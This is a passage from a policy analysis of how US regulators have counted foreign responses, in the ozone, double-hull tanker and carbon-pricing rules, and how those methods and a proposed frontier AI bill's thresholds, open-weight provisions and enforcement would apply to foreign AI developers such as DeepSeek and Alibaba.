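Two comparisons give an idea of how much this left out. If the United States cut its CFC use by 80 percent while other participants stopped at 50 percent, US benefits rose by $14 billion and costs by $3 billion. In separate scenarios without halon controls, raising the cut from 50 to 80 percent in every participating country added $65 billion to US benefits. The halon difference makes the comparison inexact, but the figures suggest that Americans would have gained about $50 billion more if the other participants had matched a stricter US limit. If the US limit had persuaded some of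 them to do so, the part of that gain from their cuts would have been a foreign spillover, but the agency did not credit any of it to the stricter US limit.

In this respect, the stricter US limit resembles a frontier AI rule more than the treaty does. Congress would set requirements for American developers and hope that others followed, with no treaty committing them to do so.

### Why the sensitivity tests were misleading

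The EPA tested how much its results depended on its assumptions about other countries. These tests counted only the value of skin cancer deaths avoided, so their figures are slightly lower than the totals above.

| Developed nations taking part | Developing nations taking part | Slower growth from new technology? | Net benefits to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | Yes | $3,465 billion |
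| 94% | 65% | Yes | $3,419 billion |
| 94% | 2.5% | Yes | $3,359 billion |
| 94% | 65% | No | $3,347 billion |
| 75% | 40% | Yes | $3,344 billion |

In this table, the lowest foreign participation rates reduced net benefits by only about 2 percent. But when the agency assumed that the US acted alone, with no foreign response, benefits fell by more than 60 percent.

The likely explanation is that each test changed only one assumption. In the low-participation test, countries outside the treaty still slowed their use of CFCs, and in the full-growth test, most countries still joined. The EPA did not test low participation and full growth together, although the first could have led to the second. If few countries had joined the treaty, companies would have had less reason to develop alternatives to CFCs.

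An analysis of a frontier AI rule could look robust for the same reason. Suppose it assumed that Mistral would adopt American testing practices and that the EU would write them into a standard. Dropping either assumption might barely change the estimated benefit, because the other would still produce most of it. But both could fail if Congress weakened the US rule or a court struck it down.

The ozone rule's benefits were so large that the EPA could justify the rule without settling how much influence it had abroad. With a discount rate of 6 percent and a value of $2 million per death avoided, the agency found that US action alone would bring $19 billion in benefits for $5 billion in costs, and that under the treaty the benefits would be $36 billion for the same cost. The benefits of a frontier AI rule may be closer to its costs, and then the assumption about foreign developers could determine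 which is larger.

### How good the forecasts were

The EPA had detailed data on US production of CFCs but still had to revise its forecasts quickly. An earlier draft of the analysis assumed that US use of the two main CFCs would grow by 2.5 percent a year. According to trade statistics cited in the final version, US production of one grew by 11 percent between 1986 and 1987, and production of the other by about 14 percent. Some of this production was exported, so these figures overstate the growth in US use, but the agency raised its projections for the years up to 1992.

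It also underestimated how far other governments would go. Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified the Montreal Protocol, and later amendments replaced the 50 percent cut with a full phaseout. Forecasts of foreign responses can therefore be too high or too low, and leaving those responses out is not always more accurate.

The link between CFC emissions and ozone loss was more certain. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Ad Hoc Scientific Meeting to Compare Model Generated Assessments of Ozone Layer* (1987) reported that scientists who met in Würzburg in April 1987 found that their models predicted similar ozone losses for a given control strategy. The models could still be wrong, and the EPA noted that none of them had predicted the ozone hole over Antarctica. But the agency could at least use them to estimate how many American skin cancers a French cut in emissions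 would prevent. Nobody has a comparable model for estimating how many attacks on Ohio hospitals a better AI safety test in Paris would prevent, so an AI analysis would need a second uncertain estimate after the one about foreign conduct.

### Double-hull tankers

The tanker rule is a better example of a US requirement that spread. After the *Exxon Valdez* spilled millions of gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. It required new tankers to have a double hull, so that a ship could tear its outer hull running aground without losing its cargo. The requirement applied to ships ordered from June 30, 1990, and older ships had to comply on a timetable that began in 1995.

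The act covered every tanker in US waters, whatever its flag. The Coast Guard expected a global impact because foreign ships carried a substantial amount of the oil that Americans imported, so it sought an international standard. In November 1990, the United States proposed a double-hull requirement to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. The proposal led to a draft known as Regulation 13F, which an IMO committee approved for circulation in July 1991 and adopted on March 6, 1992, less than two years after Congress passed the act. The committee also adopted Regulation 13G, which required existing single-hull tankers to convert or retire 25 or 30 years after delivery.

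By 1998, double hulls had become the industry standard. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) attributes the change to the US act and the international regulations that followed it.

Unlike the United States, IMO accepted a mid-deck design, which divides the cargo tanks horizontally, as an alternative to a double hull. It also set a different schedule for phasing out older ships. The United States reserved its position when the committee adopted the regulations, and in December 1992 it declared that they would not take effect for the United States without its express approval. According to MarineLink's *U.S. Double Hull Standards for Vessels Carrying Oil in Bulk* (2002), the US embassy in London deposited a similar declaration about a revised Regulation 13G in February 2002, again because of technical differences from the American act.

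International rules also influenced the American one. The Coast Guard changed its definition of the length of a ship's cargo tanks to match the international one. When commenters asked for more space between the two hulls, it refused, partly because it considered international consistency "extremely important". It also declined to relax the minimum dimensions for existing double-hull ships, since a ship that met only a looser American standard could not have traded internationally. An analyst who credited every similarity between the final texts to American influence would overstate that influence.

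The permanence of a tanker's second hull helped the rule spread, because a ship built for the American market protects every coast it passes. But a company with several ships could comply without double-hulling its whole fleet, by sending the double-hulled ships to the United States and the older ones elsewhere.

### What the Coast Guard counted

The Coast Guard announced an interim impact analysis in January 1992, after the IMO committee had approved the draft regulation and two months before the committee adopted the final one. The agency already had good reason to expect that other countries would require double hulls.

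MarineLink's *Coast Guard Study Reveals Double Hulls Will Raise Shipping Costs* reported that the requirement would add about $350 million to the cost of transporting petroleum, because double-hull ships cost more to build and maintain and carry less cargo. In the final rule, the Coast Guard projected that transport costs would gradually rise by four-tenths of a cent per gallon of oil over 25 years.

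The agency described the benefit of double hulls as a reduction in the oil spilled after groundings and collisions. Its summary does not mention any benefit from double hulls on ships that never enter US waters. However, the agency did consider how to attribute benefits among domestic rules. It warned that other rules under the same act would prevent some groundings and collisions, leaving fewer spills for double hulls to prevent, and it planned a joint analysis of all the rules to measure how they affected one another.

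Judging by this summary, the Coast Guard mentioned a global effect of the tanker rule but gave no number for it. Some of the rule's benefits also came from compliance by foreign sellers, since foreign tankers had to meet the rule to deliver oil to American ports, but the Coast Guard did not give the share of benefits that came from them. An agency should check the full interim analysis in the rulemaking docket before citing the rule, because it may contain estimates that the summary leaves out.

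The Coast Guard may have had good reason to leave the spread of double hulls abroad out of its benefits. A second hull on a tanker sailing from the Persian Gulf to Rotterdam protects European beaches but does little for Americans. The Coast Guard could have expected its rule to spread double hulls throughout the world's fleet and still have found almost no additional benefit to US residents. AI models are more like CFCs, because the harm they do crosses borders easily. The tanker rule's omission of this benefit is therefore weak evidence against counting it for frontier AI.

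Single-hull tankers also show how foreign responses can be harmful. Ships that the act barred from American ports could keep serving other countries until international rules forced them to retire. For some years, the US rule may therefore have sent more of the riskier ships to other countries. An analysis limited to American coasts would omit this harm, but one that counted the worldwide benefits of double hulls would have to subtract it.

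The effect of the act was hard to isolate even years later. When the National Research Council examined Coast Guard records of spills in US waters from 1973 to 1995, its committee had to make extraordinary efforts to get adequate data. For its study of the tanker fleet, the council assumed that every country except the United States would ratify Regulation 13G. Taking this international rule as given is a sensible way to measure what the stricter US timetable added, but it leaves out part of the act's effect if other countries adopted the rule partly because the United States had acted.

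### Other analyses to check

Several later rules might provide a precedent for counting a rule's spread abroad as a benefit, or examples of the treatments that the ozone and tanker rules illustrate poorly. An agency should read each rule's impact analysis before citing it, because a rule's subject does not show which effects its analysis counted.

- **Imported fish and food.** The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's 2016 rule requires foreign fisheries that export to the United States to protect marine mammals about as well as American fisheries do. The Food and Drug Administration's 2015 rule makes importers verify the safety of their foreign suppliers. Benefits from fish or food sold to Americans would be compliance by foreign sellers. The interesting question is whether either agency also counted safer practices for products sold elsewhere.
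- **Renewable fuel.** If Americans turn more of their corn into fuel, farmers abroad may clear land to grow food. The EPA's 2010 renewable fuel rule is therefore a natural place to look for an adverse response, and for the standard of evidence that the agency applied to it.
- **Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs).** These chemicals replaced many CFCs, and a later amendment to the Montreal Protocol limits them too. A reader of the EPA's 2021 analysis of its HFC phasedown could check whether the agency again assumed foreign participation or tried to estimate how much the US rule caused.
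- **The European Union's AI Act.** European officials have often presented the act as a model for the world. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment would be a useful comparison if it put a value on that influence instead of only mentioning it.

Commerce's own AI rules are the closest in subject. In 2024 the department proposed requiring developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests, and in January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips and model weights. If Commerce claimed safer AI development abroad as a benefit of either rule, a reviewer would expect the department to use the same method again or explain the change.

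## The climate case for counting other countries' responses

In its ozone analysis, the EPA assumed that other countries would take part in a treaty and did not estimate how much American action had persuaded them to join. Climate analysts have tried to estimate that influence. By their figures, cutting a ton of carbon dioxide in the United States brings Americans several times the benefit of its direct effect on the climate, because other countries respond by cutting their emissions too. An analyst of a frontier AI rule may be tempted to borrow this method, since no other field has a more developed one.

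### The price of a ton

The social cost of carbon is the damage, in dollars, from adding one more ton of carbon dioxide to the atmosphere in a given year. It is also the benefit of emitting one ton less. The damage includes lost harvests, worse health, flooded property and disrupted energy supplies. Economists estimate it with models that convert emissions into warming and warming into economic losses, then discount future losses to the year of the emission. With a near-term discount rate of 2 percent, EPA (2024) estimated the damage at $190 for a ton emitted in 2020 and $230 for one emitted in 2030. The 2020 figure falls to $120 at 2.5 percent and rises to $340 at 1.5 percent.

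Agencies began to use such figures regularly after a federal appeals court ruled against the Department of Transportation in 2007. The department had given carbon cuts no value in a fuel economy rule because it considered their value too uncertain. The court accepted that estimates varied but held that the value was "certainly not zero". An agency can apply that reasoning to an uncertain benefit only if it has good evidence that the benefit exists, as agencies do for carbon cuts.

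An agency also has to choose between a global value, which counts damage everywhere, and a domestic value, which counts only damage to the United States. Fraas, Graham and colleagues (2023) report in *Seven Recommendations for Pricing Greenhouse Gas Emissions* that, with the same model and a 3 percent discount rate, a ton emitted in 2020 does $51 of damage worldwide and $7 in the United States. If a rule cut a million tons at a cost of $20 million, its benefits would exceed its costs only at the global value.

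The domestic share is uncertain. The Interagency Working Group (2010), the federal officials who set the government's first common values, put it at 7 to 23 percent of the global figure. The low end came from one of their three models and the high end from the US share of world GDP. They called the range "approximate, provisional, and highly speculative" and noted that the model left out ways damage abroad could affect Americans, such as migration and political instability.

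### The reciprocity argument

OMB's 2023 circular recognized that even people who care only about Americans may have a reason to count harm to foreigners, because doing so may lead other countries to act. If every country counts only the harm its emissions do at home, every country will cut emissions too little, and Americans will suffer from other countries' emissions.

Howard and Schwartz made the argument in detail in *Think Global* (2017), using game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices. In a prisoner's dilemma that countries play only once, each does better by polluting, whatever the others do. If they play repeatedly, a country can play tit-for-tat, cooperating only as long as the others do, which gives them a reason to keep cooperating. Climate talks might also resemble two drivers meeting on a narrow road, who avoid a crash if both swerve left or both swerve right.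 In that case, a credible first move by a large country could be enough to get the others to follow.

Howard and Schwartz acknowledged that economists disagree about which game best describes climate talks, and cited an article that identified 25 possible structures. The theory therefore makes it plausible that leading by example would work, but doesn't show how likely that is.

They also looked at what other governments do. Canada had long followed the American method, and Canada and Mexico had agreed to align their estimates with it. Sweden, Germany, Britain and Norway used values high enough to reflect global damage, but had developed or adopted them independently, so their practice is weak evidence of American influence. China, Japan and India priced carbon at or below a rough estimate of their own share of the damage. China is the world's largest emitter, so its response matters more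 than those of most countries that used a global value.

Howard and Schwartz estimated that other countries' pledges under the 2015 Paris Agreement, if kept, would bring Americans at least $54 billion to $544 billion in direct benefits by 2030. This estimate covers all the pledged foreign action, including the part that American policy did not bring about.

Officials in the Obama administration disagreed about how sure they could be that other countries would respond to US action. President Obama said in August 2015 that China was getting serious about its emissions only because it saw that the United States would act too. Michael Greenstone, a former chief economist of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, was more cautious. He thought the United States would probably give up its climate rules if it learned that China would never cut its emissions.

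### What federal analyses counted

The Interagency Working Group gave two main reasons for using a global value. A ton emitted in the United States does damage around the world, and the United States could not prevent substantial climate change alone even if it cut its emissions to zero. It needed other countries to act and was encouraging them to do so.

The group calculated the damage from one ton of emissions and left agencies to multiply that by the tons their own rules would remove. It did not estimate how many tons other countries would cut in response to a US rule. Other countries' policies entered its models only through five projections of world emissions. Four assumed business as usual, and one was consistent with widespread action by governments. The group used the same projections whether or not the United States issued a rule.

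The EPA's newer figure also measures the damage from one additional ton, so it does not include a multiplier for foreign cuts. The agency thought that global estimates would promote international cooperation, and Fraas and colleagues agreed. That is a reason to publish a global estimate, but it does not show what other countries will do in response.

The Clean Power Plan, the EPA's 2015 rule on carbon dioxide from power plants, seems to have taken the same approach. Industry groups and states that challenged the plan in court objected to the global value, arguing that only 10 percent of the claimed benefits would go to Americans. President Obama made his remark about China in the speech announcing the plan. The EPA does not appear to have counted any Chinese emissions cuts among the plan's benefits, but an agency should confirm this in the 2015 impact analysis before citing it.

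In these analyses, reciprocity was a reason to choose the global value. That choice still made the estimated benefit of each ton about seven times as large. Jason Furman, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under Obama, described the global value as "like a proxy" that accounted for policy changes in other countries as well as domestic benefits.

The global value of a ton of emissions is a poor proxy for how other countries respond, because it depends on how much damage foreigners suffer. It would be about the same whether China matched a US rule or ignored it completely.

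Federal agencies have largely stopped using these figures. In January 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14154 disbanded the interagency group and withdrew its estimates. In May 2025, OMB told agencies to stop putting a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a statute plainly requires it. An agency that used the climate work to support an AI rule would therefore be citing a practice the White House has mostly ended.

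### The climate reciprocity ratio

In Rhodium Group's *Calculating the Climate Reciprocity Ratio for the US*, Trevor Houser and Kate Larsen tried to estimate the foreign response directly. Under the Paris Agreement, each government sets its own emissions target. Houser and Larsen divided the cuts other countries had pledged by the cuts the United States had pledged.

They took each country's baseline mainly from the International Energy Agency's forecast of November 2014, just before the main pledges. They calculated what each country would emit if it kept its pledge, and counted the difference from the baseline as its pledged cut. They left out pledges that depended on foreign aid and pledges that would not have reduced emissions below the forecast. The US pledge came to between 6.2 and 7.6 billion tons from 2015 to 2030, and the other countries' pledges to between 42 and 46 billion. The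 other countries' pledged cuts were therefore 6.1 to 6.8 times the US cut.

To convert this into a benefit, let *d* be the value to Americans of one ton less in the atmosphere. As with CFCs, it doesn't matter where the cut happens. If each ton cut at home leads to *r* tons of cuts abroad, Americans gain *d* from the domestic ton and *rd* from the foreign ones, for a total of *d*(1 + *r*). The first Trump administration used a domestic value of $8.52 for a ton emitted in 2030. With Houser and Larsen's ratio, this rises to between $60 and $67, close to the Obama administration's global value of about $62.

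They saw this match as evidence for using the global value. But if Americans suffer a share *s* of the world's damage, *d*(1 + *r*) equals the global value only when *r* = (1 − *s*)/*s*. With the 14 percent share in their example, *r* has to be about 6. Across the interagency group's range of 7 to 23 percent, the required *r* falls from about 13 to about 3. The size of other countries' pledges need not depend on the American share of climate damage, so the close match was partly luck.

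A second paper, *Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges to Reduce Greenhouse Gas Emissions?* (Houser, Larsen and Greenstone 2023), used a different scenario from the same 2014 forecast and counted only cuts in the year 2030. The United States had pledged to cut 1.35 billion tons and the other countries 5.26 billion, a ratio of 3.9. Changes in method had lowered the estimate for the first Paris pledges by about 40 percent, though no government had changed its pledge.

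For the pledges that governments updated in 2020 and 2021, the ratio was 2.5 or 3.0, depending on the baseline. For promises to reach net-zero emissions around mid-century, it was 7.0 to 10.8 in 2050.

*Are other countries reciprocating U.S. climate promises?* (2021), from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, implies a much lower figure of about 0.4 tons cut abroad for each extra American ton. The institute looked at which countries had raised their targets in response to President Biden's new pledge. It found that the new targets would lower emissions in 2030 by 1,197 million tons, with 71 percent of the reduction coming from the United States. Japan and Canada had raised their targets substantially, India and Russia had not changed theirs, and R Street assumed no change in China's 2030 emissions. The paper came out before that year's climate conference in Glasgow, so its figure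 omits any later responses.

The table applies each ratio to the domestic value of $8.52.

| Estimate | Foreign tons per US ton | Value to Americans of one ton cut at home |
|---|---|---|
| No foreign response | 0 | $9 |
| R Street Institute, response to Biden's pledge | 0.4 | $12 |
| Houser and colleagues, updated pledges | 2.5–3.0 | $30–34 |
| Houser and colleagues, first Paris pledges | 3.9 | $42 |
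| Rhodium Group, first Paris pledges | 6.1–6.8 | $60–67 |

### Why the ratio is not a multiplier

The formula *d*(1 + *r*) is correct if *r* is the number of foreign tons that the American ton causes. Houser and his co-authors measured the number of tons that other countries pledged alongside it, which can be very different.

If the United States had pledged half as much and no other country had changed its plans, the ratio would have doubled from 3.9 to 7.8 without any increase in US influence. A small country that pledged 10 million tons would have a ratio of about 660, because the rest of the world pledged about 6.6 billion, but nobody would conclude that each ton it cut had led to 660 tons of cuts elsewhere. The US ratio also tends to rise over time simply because the US share of world emissions is falling.

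Houser and colleagues acknowledged that their estimates "cannot be considered causal", but they thought American commitments appeared to prompt foreign ones. Their main evidence was the timing. In November 2014, after nine months of negotiations, Presidents Obama and Xi announced their targets together and said they hoped to inspire other countries. By the start of the Paris conference a year later, 151 countries had announced targets.

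The joint announcement probably helped, but governments had already agreed in 2013 to submit their targets well before the conference, so many of the 151 would have done so anyway. New technology or pressure from voters could also have led several governments to promise more at about the same time. The later round of pledges is even harder to credit to the United States. The European Union and China were among the first large emitters to announce new targets, and their cuts count toward the American ratio even though the United States announced its own target only later, after Biden took office.

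An analyst could adjust for this by multiplying *r* by the share of foreign cuts that the United States caused. If that share were a quarter, a ratio of 3.9 would shrink to about 1, and the ton would be worth $17 instead of $42. But no one has a reliable estimate of the share, and without one the ratio is of little use for estimating the benefit of an American rule.

Even a good estimate of how other countries respond to the whole US pledge might not apply to one more rule. Other governments respond mainly to the national target, and a rule on power plants is only one way to meet it. If the government would otherwise have met the target another way, the rule gives other countries nothing new to match. Houser and his co-authors argued that domestic policies that help meet the target deserve credit for foreign cuts. Their argument is more convincing if a US failure to keep its promise would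 have led other countries to abandon theirs.

Countries may also fail to cut emissions as much as they pledge. Fraas and colleagues pointed out that most countries were failing to meet their Paris commitments, though Rhodium Group had earlier judged that China, the European Union and Japan appeared to be on track to meet their first targets. The 2023 paper defended the use of pledges by arguing that actual emissions also reflect unexpected changes in technology and economic growth. This is a good reason to use pledges when studying what governments intended. But Americans benefit only if emissions fall, so a regulatory analysis also has to estimate how many of their pledges governments will keep.

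### The critics' alternative

The economists Ted Gayer and W. Kip Viscusi argued against the global value in 2016. They called reciprocity "elusive" and thought the United States should wait for a comprehensive, enforceable treaty before using the global value, because using it earlier could weaken US efforts to get other countries to act. Howard and Schwartz replied that if reciprocity would justify the global value, a workable strategy for achieving reciprocity should justify it too. They also warned that returning to a domestic value could lead other countries to abandon their pledges.

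Howard and Schwartz's reply defends a diplomatic strategy well, since a government may sensibly go first without knowing whether others will follow. But an impact analysis has to estimate the expected result, including the chance that the strategy fails, so assuming that it succeeds would overstate the benefit.

Fraas, Viscusi and colleagues wanted analysts to say which countries would cut their emissions because of US action, by how much and by what date. This seems the right standard, because it focuses on cuts that US action would cause and lets others check the estimate. They based their binding-agreement test, which OMB rejected, on the traditional practice of counting only changes in behavior that current law requires. Their recommendation to publish both the domestic and the global value is easier to accept, because it lets readers see how much of the benefit depends on the choice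 between them.

### What carries over to AI

An analyst of a frontier AI rule could apply Fraas and colleagues' question to companies and ask which foreign developers would change their conduct because of the rule, how, and by when. The formula is much harder to transfer, because safety tests have no common unit like the ton. Better testing at DeepSeek might prevent more harm than the same improvement at OpenAI, because DeepSeek's safeguards were weaker to begin with. But it might prevent less if users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. The analyst would therefore have to value each developer's change separately.

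Houser and his co-authors could also compare dozens of governments' pledges with an independent forecast. There is no similar table of AI developers' pledges, with quantities and dates, and no standard forecast of how they would test their models without a US rule. Using an independent forecast is still a useful precaution. Many developing countries had promised cuts from their own business-as-usual forecasts, and several of these were well above the independent one that Houser and his co-authors used, which made the promises look more ambitious. A foreign AI company that wants credit for its safety work has a similar reason to understate what it would have done anyway.

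The 2023 paper's main estimate used pledges from 57 countries that would have reduced emissions below the forecast. AI has only six main foreign developers, so one company's decision could account for most of the estimated benefit, and an average would hide this. But with so few companies, an analyst can study each one's products, customers and past conduct in some detail.

Reciprocity also occurs mainly between governments. Mistral has no reason to test its models more carefully to reciprocate a Commerce Department rule, though it might do so to win American customers. The climate argument therefore applies to whether France or China would regulate its own developers. Even for governments, the best evidence of American influence is the joint climate announcement with China, which followed months of negotiation. If China tightened its AI rules after similar talks, an analyst would have to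 separate the effect of the US rule from that of the diplomacy.

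## Which foreign developers the rule binds directly

The rule will legally require some of the changes that foreign developers make. The analyst has to exclude these changes before estimating the foreign spillover to avoid counting the same benefit twice.

The FRONTIER Act imposes more duties at each higher tier, so the analyst has to check each change against the duties of the developer's tier. If Mistral were in the lowest tier, its transparency reports would be compliance, but a risk framework, which the Act requires only of the two higher tiers, could be a spillover. Mistral's motives would not affect this classification, so a required report would be compliance even if Mistral published it mainly to please American customers.

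### The thresholds

In the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, a frontier developer is "an entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations (calculations such as additions and multiplications). Later fine-tuning counts toward the total, so a developer can exceed the threshold by continuing to train an older model. The definition does not depend on where the company's headquarters or data centers are.

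To enter either of the higher tiers, a developer must meet thresholds for both revenue and spending on AI development. A large frontier developer had more than $50 million in revenue over the preceding 36 months and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large one, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

The revenue test has no geographic limit and includes affiliates, so Alibaba's online shopping business would count, and the income of High-Flyer, the hedge fund whose founder also controls DeepSeek, might too. The spending test covers only amounts "paid or incurred in interstate or foreign commerce". In American law, foreign commerce usually means commerce between the United States and other countries. If a court read the phrase that way, DeepSeek's purchases from an American chip supplier would count, but its salaries in Hangzhou and its Chinese-made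 chips might not. A Chinese developer could then spend billions of dollars and stay out of the large tier. A court might instead treat the phrase as boilerplate and count all spending, which would fit better with a law about catastrophic risk.

California's SB 53 uses the same 10²⁶ threshold but a simpler test of size. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, whatever they spent on AI. A company with $100 million in revenue and $1.5 billion in development spending over three years would therefore be large under the federal bill but not in California, while one with $600 million in revenue last year and little AI spending would be large only in California. This could matter for the baseline because California already binds some developers that the federal bill would put in its lowest tier.

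New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, applied to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. That wording could cover a foreign company with no office there if New Yorkers used its model. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to SB 53, so an analyst should check the geographic clause and the size test in the final text.

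### The six main foreign developers

The table applies the federal thresholds to the six companies. "Probably" marks a judgment based on the company's general size, not a published account.

| Developer | Model above 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $50 million | Revenue above $5 billion | AI spending of $1 billion | AI spending of $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Unknown | Probably | Probably not | Unknown | Probably not |
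| DeepSeek | Unknown | Unknown | Probably not | Unknown | Unknown |
| Alibaba | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Probably | Unknown |
| Moonshot | Unknown | Probably | Probably not | Unknown | Unknown |
| Zhipu | Unknown | Probably | Probably not | Unknown | Unknown |
| Xiaomi | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |

Of the six developers, only Alibaba and Xiaomi seem likely to pass the revenue test for the top tier, in which a licensed verifier judges whether the safeguards are good enough. Each takes in far more than $5 billion a year, mostly from businesses other than AI. The other four would probably have to do no more than publish a framework and undergo a yearly audit.

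Alibaba's published spending, though large, may not settle whether the bill covers the company. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. The bill would count spending on chips for training, whether or not the company's accountants treat it as an investment, but not spending on chips that run websites for Alibaba's cloud customers. Alibaba has not published the split, and the "foreign commerce" phrase could reduce the countable total further.

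The unknowns about computing power matter most, because a company that has never crossed 10²⁶ operations has no obligations under the bill, however rich it is. An analyst can estimate the operations used to train a model by multiplying together six, the number of parameters active for each token (a piece of text), and the number of tokens in the training data. In December 2024, DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens for its V3 model, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or one-thirtieth of the threshold. That model is two years old and its successors may have used far more, so the analyst would need to repeat the calculation for each company's newest model and seek an independent estimate where the company has not published the numbers.

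### What the thresholds miss

V3 performed about as well as leading American models of its time on many tests, but the bill would not have covered a model like it. The spending threshold has a similar weakness. DeepSeek put the rental cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million, and $1 billion would pay for almost 180 such runs. That figure excludes salaries, failed experiments and chip purchases, so the company spent much more in total, but one capable model can add very little to that total.

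Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, makes the problem worse. It can pass on some of the stronger model's abilities at much lower cost, and the computation that went into the stronger model does not appear to count toward the new model's 10²⁶ threshold. Zhou (2026) writes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to distill its Claude models in October. The bill's drafters knew about distillation, since an emergency order against one model also covers later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, but they did not use distillation to decide who is a frontier developer.

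King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, criticized its thresholds. The Under Secretary can raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computation. King would let the threshold move both ways, or have the bill also cover any model that scores high enough on tests of dangerous abilities. He also thought either high revenue or high spending should be enough for the top tier, because a research company could spend more than $10 billion before it sold anything. Both objections apply to developers everywhere, but the first matters particularly for Chinese companies, which have had less access to advanced chips.

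American export controls may keep some foreign developers below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reported that under a November 2026 Commerce rule, chip suppliers need permission to sell to data centers that rent Chinese companies more computing power than about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips provide. If each chip sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, 330 of them would need almost ten years to reach the threshold. But Commerce had approved 75,000 chips for Alibaba by May, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues described, though none had shipped by then. If each of those sustained 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, together they would reach the threshold in about a month.

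Chinese developers may have other chips, so the controls may not keep them below the threshold. But the better the controls work, the fewer Chinese developers the bill would cover directly, and the more any improvement in their conduct would depend on spillover.

### What "deploy" means for open weights

Under the bill, a developer deploys a model when it offers the model, in interstate or foreign commerce, to outsiders who may use, change or copy it or build it into other software. Posting weights for download fits this definition well, since the bill does not require a sale and has no exemption for open-weight models. The bill also lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a substantial modification, so a company that first offered a model through its website and later posted the weights might have to publish a second transparency report.

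The definition excludes access whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company could claim this exclusion by calling its download a research release, but the claim would be weak if the license let anyone use the model commercially.

Where a developer posts its weights may also matter. Many developers use Hugging Face, an American site, which clearly connects the release to the United States. If Alibaba posted a model only on ModelScope, its own Chinese site, Americans could still download it, but Alibaba could argue more convincingly that it had not offered the model on the American market.

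Several duties are hard to apply once a developer has released a model's weights openly. The framework must explain how the developer secures its *nonpublic* weights, but the released weights are public. Unauthorized access to a model's weights is a critical safety incident, but a permissive license authorizes everyone to download and change them. A developer must report harm within 72 hours of learning enough to believe it has occurred, but it may never learn what someone did with a copy on a private computer. Large developers must also keep their audit reports for as long as a model is deployed and for five years afterwards, which might mean forever if deployment includes copies that nobody can withdraw.

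An American cloud company that runs a downloaded Chinese model has not trained it, so the company is not a frontier developer and does not have to publish a transparency report on it. If the Chinese developer ignored the bill, Americans could use the model through a well-known American company without anyone having published the required information. It is less clear whether a startup that fine-tunes the model is a frontier developer, because the bill counts the operations used in the original training as well as those used in fine-tuning. On one reading, a startup that did a few hours of extra training on a model above the threshold would become a frontier developer. Commerce's regulations on substantial modifications could reduce this uncertainty.

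### Does US law apply to conduct abroad?

American courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. The phrase "foreign commerce" is unlikely to overcome this presumption, because the Supreme Court held in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010) that a general reference to foreign commerce in a statute's definitions does not.

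If Congress has not clearly indicated that a statute applies abroad, a court asks what conduct the statute focuses on and whether that conduct happened in the United States. The Supreme Court set out this approach in *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016). In *Abitron v. Hetronic* (2023), a trademark case, it added that effects in the United States are not enough if the relevant conduct happened abroad.

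Under these decisions, courts could uphold some of the FRONTIER Act's duties for foreign developers and reject others. DeepSeek offers its model to people in Ohio when it deploys the model there, so the transparency report requirement has a good chance of surviving a challenge. A requirement about how DeepSeek's staff test an unreleased model in Hangzhou, or a required report on risks from internal use, is much less likely to survive. The government could answer that the relevant conduct is the American release, because the framework protects Americans from models that reach them. No court has interpreted the bill, so both outcomes are possible.

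Only one provision suggests that the bill's drafters had foreign companies in mind. A large developer must register the address of its principal place of business and of "each office it maintains in the United States", which suggests that the principal place could be elsewhere. The bill has no section on foreign developers and does not require them to appoint an American agent to receive legal papers, whereas the European Union's AI Act requires many foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a local agent. The bill also does not recognize foreign audits, although Mistral could apparently hire a French firm for the bill's yearly compliance audit, because the auditor must be competent and independent but does not need an American license. A very large developer would need a verifier licensed by Commerce, even if a European regulator had already approved its safeguards.

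### Penalties and pressure

A developer that ignored the bill's reporting rules would risk a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million in a year for a single continuing violation. The Attorney General would have to sue to collect the penalty. If the company had American bank accounts, offices or customers who owed it money, a US court could order payment from those. Otherwise the government would need help from a court in the company's own country, and courts traditionally refuse to enforce another country's penal laws. A Chinese court would be particularly unlikely to enforce the penalty against DeepSeek.

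Emergency orders may also be delayed, because they take effect only when the government serves them on the developer. Formal service in China goes through the Ministry of Justice and can take months, and the bill provides no quicker method for a company without an American office.

American companies that help the developer reach its users may be easier to put pressure on than the developer itself. An emergency order binds anyone who knows about it and acts "in concert or participation" with the developer. That could plausibly cover an app store that distributes DeepSeek's app, or a cloud company that hosts its service under a contract. A cloud company that downloaded the weights without a contract could argue that it was acting independently. Blocking the app would also leave existing copies of the weights in use.

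For ordinary violations, the Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction, and federal injunctions also bind people who knowingly help a defendant disobey. Getting an injunction would take longer, and the government would first have to show that the court had power over the developer.

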